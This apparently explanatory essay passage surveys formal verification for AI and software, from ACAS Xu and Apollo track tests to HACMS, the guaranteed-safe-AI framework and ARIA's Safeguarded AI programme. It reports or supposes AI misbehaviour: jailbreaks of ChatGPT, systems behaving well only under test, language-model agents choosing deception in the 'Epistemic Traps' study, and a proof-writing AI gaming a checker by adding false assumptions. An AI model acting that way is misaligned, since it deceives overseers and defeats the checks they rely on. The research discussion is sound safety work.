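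This experiment used networks built to mislead, so it doesn't show how often ordinary networks would fail. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already reported failures in networks that nobody had tampered with. The running networks misclassified slightly altered copies of images that a verifier had classed as safe. The verifier had proved robustness for these images by only a tiny margin. Requiring a larger margin would exclude such cases if the machine's rounding error can be limited, but there may be no useful limit for a network from an untrusted supplier.

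One remedy is to fix the order of operations, the number format and the rounding rules in the deployed system, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will need such strong assumptions, because checking every possible order of operations would take far too much computation. Bak and Tran's method avoids part of the problem because it runs the network on a finite list of inputs instead of reasoning about its formula. The aircraft's computer must still produce the same outputs as the one used for the proof.

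### From simulation to the test track

A street with a pedestrian is harder to model than flight at constant speed, which takes only a few equations. Developers of self-driving cars rely on detailed simulators, which are useful only if they resemble real streets closely enough. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured how well results from one simulator carried over to a test track in California. The team, which included Seshia, applied the search for failures that he, Sadigh and Sastry had recommended.

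The researchers chose a single scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They described it in Scenic, a programming language for specifying scenes with random elements. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The safety specification, G (dist > 2.5 m), required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian at all times. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so this allows a gap of only 40 centimetres in front of the car.

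The researchers ran 1,294 simulations in a digital copy of the track, using Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. The car broke the specification in 2% of them. They picked two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe, and two that were comfortably safe. They then repeated these seven cases on the track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian, in 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
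|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe but close to unsafe | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs. Overall, 14 of the 15 runs (93.3%) that should have been safe were safe. The exception was a near miss in which the distance fell to 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation.

The search worked well as a way of choosing tests. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and another half-day allowed around 25 runs. If only 2% of cases are unsafe, 25 picked at random would probably include none or one. The search led the team to real failures, and the recordings suggested causes. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. In the remaining four, it kept switching between giving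 way and going ahead.

The simulator was not good enough to base guarantees on. A proof can be transferred from simulation to reality if the two never differ by more than a known amount in position or timing. When Fremont and colleagues fed the measured conditions of four track runs back into the simulator, the car's simulated path differed from the real one by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. Repeated runs of the same simulation also differed, because Apollo didn't always behave the same way. Some of the mismatch with the track runs came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

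The percentages come from one scenario, one car and a few repeated cases, so they shouldn't be taken as general rates. The near miss still shows that a case can be safe by more than three metres in simulation and unsafe on its first real run.

### Bugs around verified software

Conventional software has a longer record of verified parts in use. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can be lost or repeated and servers can crash at any moment. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate.

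They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Mature systems without verification have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have done their job. All 16 were in or around the parts that the proofs took for granted:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi could destroy its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
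| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tool accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Several came from simple false assumptions about the environment, for example that the network never delivers a message twice. Another was in code that Verdi generated from a verified program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code ran out of memory, which can't happen to the mathematical function in the proof.

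The IronFleet bug shows how a gap in a specification can go unnoticed. The program guarded against repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. Anyone who relied on the proof and assumed that it did would have been misled.

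Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how common such faults are, and a search of this kind may miss some bugs. But the pattern is useful to engineers, because the connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines long. Tests aimed at the boundaries of the verified parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The search found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which left the least code unverified.

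### Attacking a verified helicopter

The best-known success came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its researchers used formal methods to protect a small quadcopter and then Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). A "red team" of professional attackers tested the vehicles before the work began and again at the end of each phase.

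At the end of the programme, the red team tried to hack the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board. The red team failed, and the pilots said they couldn't tell the difference between the verified software and the original. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since. In 2021, hackers at the DEF CON security conference tried to hack the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they could break into its camera software but could go no further, because the design kept the camera separate from the flight controls.

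The red team's own account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious. It credits the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end and that the programme had ruled some of the vulnerabilities found earlier out of scope. The two accounts can both be true, because a system can resist every attempt to seize its controls and still have other weaknesses.

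Unlike in the study of distributed systems, the same team attacked the HACMS vehicles before and after the work, so the improvement is clear. It is harder to tell how much of it came from the proofs, because the developers also redesigned the software to keep its parts separate and repaired weaknesses that the red team found along the way. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher concludes only that systems built with formal methods can be significantly more secure than is normal. The attacks tested whether an outsider could take control of the vehicle, not whether its software would make good decisions in traffic, where the ACAS Xu networks failed.

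## The argument for guaranteeing behaviour in the world

Valid proofs about the ACAS Xu networks didn't prevent collisions in simulation. Guaranteeing behaviour in the world requires a model of the surroundings, which for a household robot or a chatbot include people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to supply such a guarantee anyway. The 17 authors include Seshia, who with Sadigh and Sastry had made the case for verified AI, and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*.

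Proponents of guaranteed safe AI begin with the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Proponents want AI to meet the standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear plants, whose developers must show that they are safe. They cite bridges as a precedent, since about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This precedent supports explicit models more than it supports proofs, because bridge engineers relied on calculations, safety margins and tests rather than formal verification.

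### The three components

The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model, which corresponds to E, describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. The safety specification, which corresponds to Φ, sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the proof procedure that provides the guarantee that the AI, S, satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

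The definition also adds two requirements to those of ordinary formal verification. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every potential future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification, overestimating these effects where feasible.

In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For example, suppose a warehouse robot has to pass a worker, and its probability of doing so without a collision must be at least 0.999. The world model gives probabilities for failures of the brakes and sensors. For the worker, it only lists three things that could happen:

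| What the worker does | Probability of no collision at full speed | Probability of no collision at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 1 | 1 |
| Walks on | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| Turns back | 0.98 | 0.9995 |

The verifier uses the lowest number in each column, so it rejects full speed and approves low speed. If the model instead included a 1% chance that the worker turns back, full speed would pass, with an overall probability of at least 0.9993. Using that figure would be reasonable with good data on the worker. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for world models that handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where we can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where we have no sound basis for doing so.

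This calculation doesn't include the neural network that plans the robot's route. The verifier can check each proposed action before the robot carries it out, even if no one understands how the network works. This avoids the main limitation of α,β-CROWN and similar tools, which can't analyse networks the size of a frontier language model. The approach works only if every action has to pass the check first.

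### From outputs to outcomes

Reluplex's proofs relate a network's inputs to its outputs. A world model lets the specification refer to outcomes as well, including ones nobody can observe directly.

Harm is the obvious example, and an appendix to the paper defines it using a causal model, a score from 0 to 1 for each outcome, and a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if the outcome scores below the default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug, the patient ends up at 0.4, and the default is 0.7. The recommendation caused harm if another drug would have brought the patient to 0.6, but not if every alternative would have left the patient at 0.4 or lower.

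With a default of 0.3, the same recommendation would be harmless, so whoever chooses the default largely determines what counts as harm. The model also has to predict what the other drug would have done to this patient, which nobody will observe. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the definition as a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

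Chatbots are harder still, because the effect of advice depends on who follows it and how. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way of reading a network's beliefs. Another option is to specify something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that plans well may then find actions that score as safe and still do harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues did for cars, avoids some of these difficulties, but it doesn't rule out harmful actions that score as safe.

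The world model mostly represents people, like the worker in the warehouse, as sets of possible behaviours. An accurate model of human behaviour that people could also read may be impossible, and it would itself amount to a human-level AI. A set is easier to write down, but the more behaviours it includes, the fewer actions the verifier can approve.

### Degrees of rigour

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

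| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
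| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also examine the system's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At levels 6 and 7, a search would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, but nobody can tell how much remains uncovered when it stops. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains. Level 9 provides a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. A formal proof needs only level 9, because a small program can check a proof that is too long for people to read.

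Engineers can mix levels within one system, with a strict model of the sensors, for instance, and a looser one of the people nearby.

### What errors in the model do to a guarantee

Every world model will sometimes be wrong, and the paper gives a simple formula for the effect. Suppose someone has proved that a system meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The system then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least:

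(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001 and n is 10,000, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. With this model, confidence stays above 99% for only 100 steps. Keeping it above 99% for all 10,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million.

The 37% is a minimum, and the real chance of success could be much higher because many errors in a model are harmless. But the formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step stays at or below ε, whatever happened in earlier steps. If ε is instead an average over many runs, every run could contain an error, each at a different step, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 − nε, which is 0 here.

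Someone has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, because no proof can supply it, so the guarantee still depends on testing. Average accuracy isn't enough, because a planner that looks for the best-scoring action will tend to choose actions that the model rates too highly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, since errors anywhere from observation to execution can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a line of research that aims for learned models that people can analyse formally and whose errors they can measure.

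Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes each proof easier but doesn't remove the accumulated risk. A hundred approvals of a hundred steps each bring the total back to 37%, unless engineers find and correct errors in the model between approvals. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitoring at run time and a trustworthy backup, as do Seshia and colleagues.

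### Whether anyone can build the model

Biology has no complete set of rules that a verifier could use to work out what a new virus would do to a person. Even with such rules, nobody could measure a human body in enough detail to supply the starting conditions. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell, and a person has trillions of more complicated ones. Yet one of the paper's examples is an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The paper concedes in a footnote that perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

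The paper also makes a much more modest proposal, for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The idea is based on earlier work by two of its authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. The proof needs no model of the human body. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, or refuse any order that lacks a digital signature from a regulator, and engineers could prove that it always does so. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that they missed or approved by mistake.

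The objection is strong against the first proposal but weak against the second, which resembles existing verified software.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also give a more general reply, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but the AI's knowledge might be stored in its weights in a form no verifier could use, and an AI can do a lot of damage by accident without understanding the world well.

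### Whether it would be worth the cost

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects on practical grounds. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, and he thinks formal verification deserves a place among other safety methods. But he thinks even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat the network's rounded arithmetic as exact. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that checks only proposed actions.

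His second point, which is harder to answer, is that a world model just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This helps when the assumptions are few and readable, such as a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, but much less when a machine has learned the model and no person can follow it.

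Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers could avoid the risks of AI by having it write verified software to use in its place, because people will still use machine learning for the tasks it does better than ordinary programs. Restricting AI to giving advice doesn't help much either, because anyone can add a few lines of code that carry the advice out. The guaranteed safe AI approach leaves room for machine learning behind the gate. Its proponents expect the cost per system to fall, since developers could reuse specifications and verification tools, whereas each new model needs a fresh round of tests, but neither side offers figures.

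A gatekeeper will also refuse some safe actions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that this can't be avoided entirely. If cases can be arbitrarily complex, no fixed, sound verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power is available. The complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. The theorem limits how useful a gatekeeper can be, but doesn't imply that it would approve unsafe actions. Designers can respond by building systems whose actions are simple enough to verify.

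### When the right model isn't among the candidates

A policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if every model under consideration is wrong, as Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, point out. They study an agent that can be honest, for a payoff of 10, or deceive, which pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. If p is the probability of getting caught, deception looks better when:

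100(1 − p) − 100p > 10

This holds whenever p is below 0.45. Suppose p is really 0.9, but the agent's model allows only values from 0 to 0.1. Each time the agent gets caught, its estimate moves towards 0.1 but cannot exceed it. At 0.1, deception appears to be worth 80 on average when it is actually worth −80, and further experience cannot correct the mistake.

Xu and colleagues tried this on six language models, using prompts to set the agents' beliefs. The overconfident agents kept deceiving almost every time, even as detection became nearly certain, while the pessimistic ones hardly ever deceived, even when the risk was zero. Because the beliefs came from the prompts, the experiment may partly show that language models follow instructions, but the algebra doesn't depend on the experiment.

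The faulty model in this example belongs to the agent. Guaranteed safe AI keeps the world model separate from the AI being checked, but the same problem applies. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to learn world models by weighing many theories against the data, and more data won't help them find a theory they haven't included. A monitor might reveal that all the theories are wrong, if the evidence appears before the damage is done.

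Xu and colleagues also object that the definition covers a fixed policy and a fixed model, while a system that keeps learning may drift into bad behaviour later. Repeated verification would address some of this problem. Under their own definition, an AI is safe only if every behaviour the agent could settle into is safe. To work out those behaviours, one must know how the real environment responds, so their approach also needs a good model of the world.

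### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024, in a programme called Safeguarded AI that runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's director, and Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, now runs it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable gatekeepers.

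In November 2025, the programme dropped a funding round for teams that would have developed specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the teams went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Such a firewall could protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which are exposed to attack because they now send over the internet what used to travel on dedicated wires.

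Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where tests on the HACMS helicopter had already shown that verified software could withstand attacks. It plans to expand to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

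Neither reason implies that guarantees about behaviour in the world are impossible, but the programme has started with the part of the problem where formal methods were already strong. A firewall handles data in known formats, and its specification doesn't need a theory of harm. A proof about a firewall that an AI helped to make also doesn't cover what the AI itself might do elsewhere. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government what matters most for AI security. Formal verification of security properties, to block specific actions such as unauthorised data transfers, ranked ninth.

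### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised labour, and suggested that AI could do much of that work. Claude has begun to do so by writing proofs about open-source libraries. Few people would have paid specialists to write proofs about so many libraries.

People need to trust only the program that checks such a proof, not the AI that wrote it. An AI could therefore propose a plan for running a power grid and attach a proof that the plan is safe, and the operator's computer would check the proof before anyone carries out the plan. Dalrymple expects AI systems to have more trouble cheating this check than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover every case.

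The checker, however, takes the specification and the world model as given. The faulty traffic-light controller, which turned both lights green when cars were waiting on both roads, passes if we add to E the assumption that cars never wait on both roads at once. The proof is valid, but the crossing is as dangerous as before. An AI trained to produce as many proofs as possible might well learn to add assumptions like this one, because adding them takes less work than repairing the controller.

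Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions behind them, and the programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Users also need a way to know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, not a different version. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification (checking whether developers built the system right) from validation (checking whether they built the right system). Theorem proving speeds up verification but not validation.

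AI can help with validation too, for example by finding cases where two versions of a specification give different results. People then have to decide which version they want. They also need evidence that the world model is accurate, and some of that evidence goes out of date. Once drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may become more aggressive around them, and a proof that assumed the old behaviour would still pass the checker.
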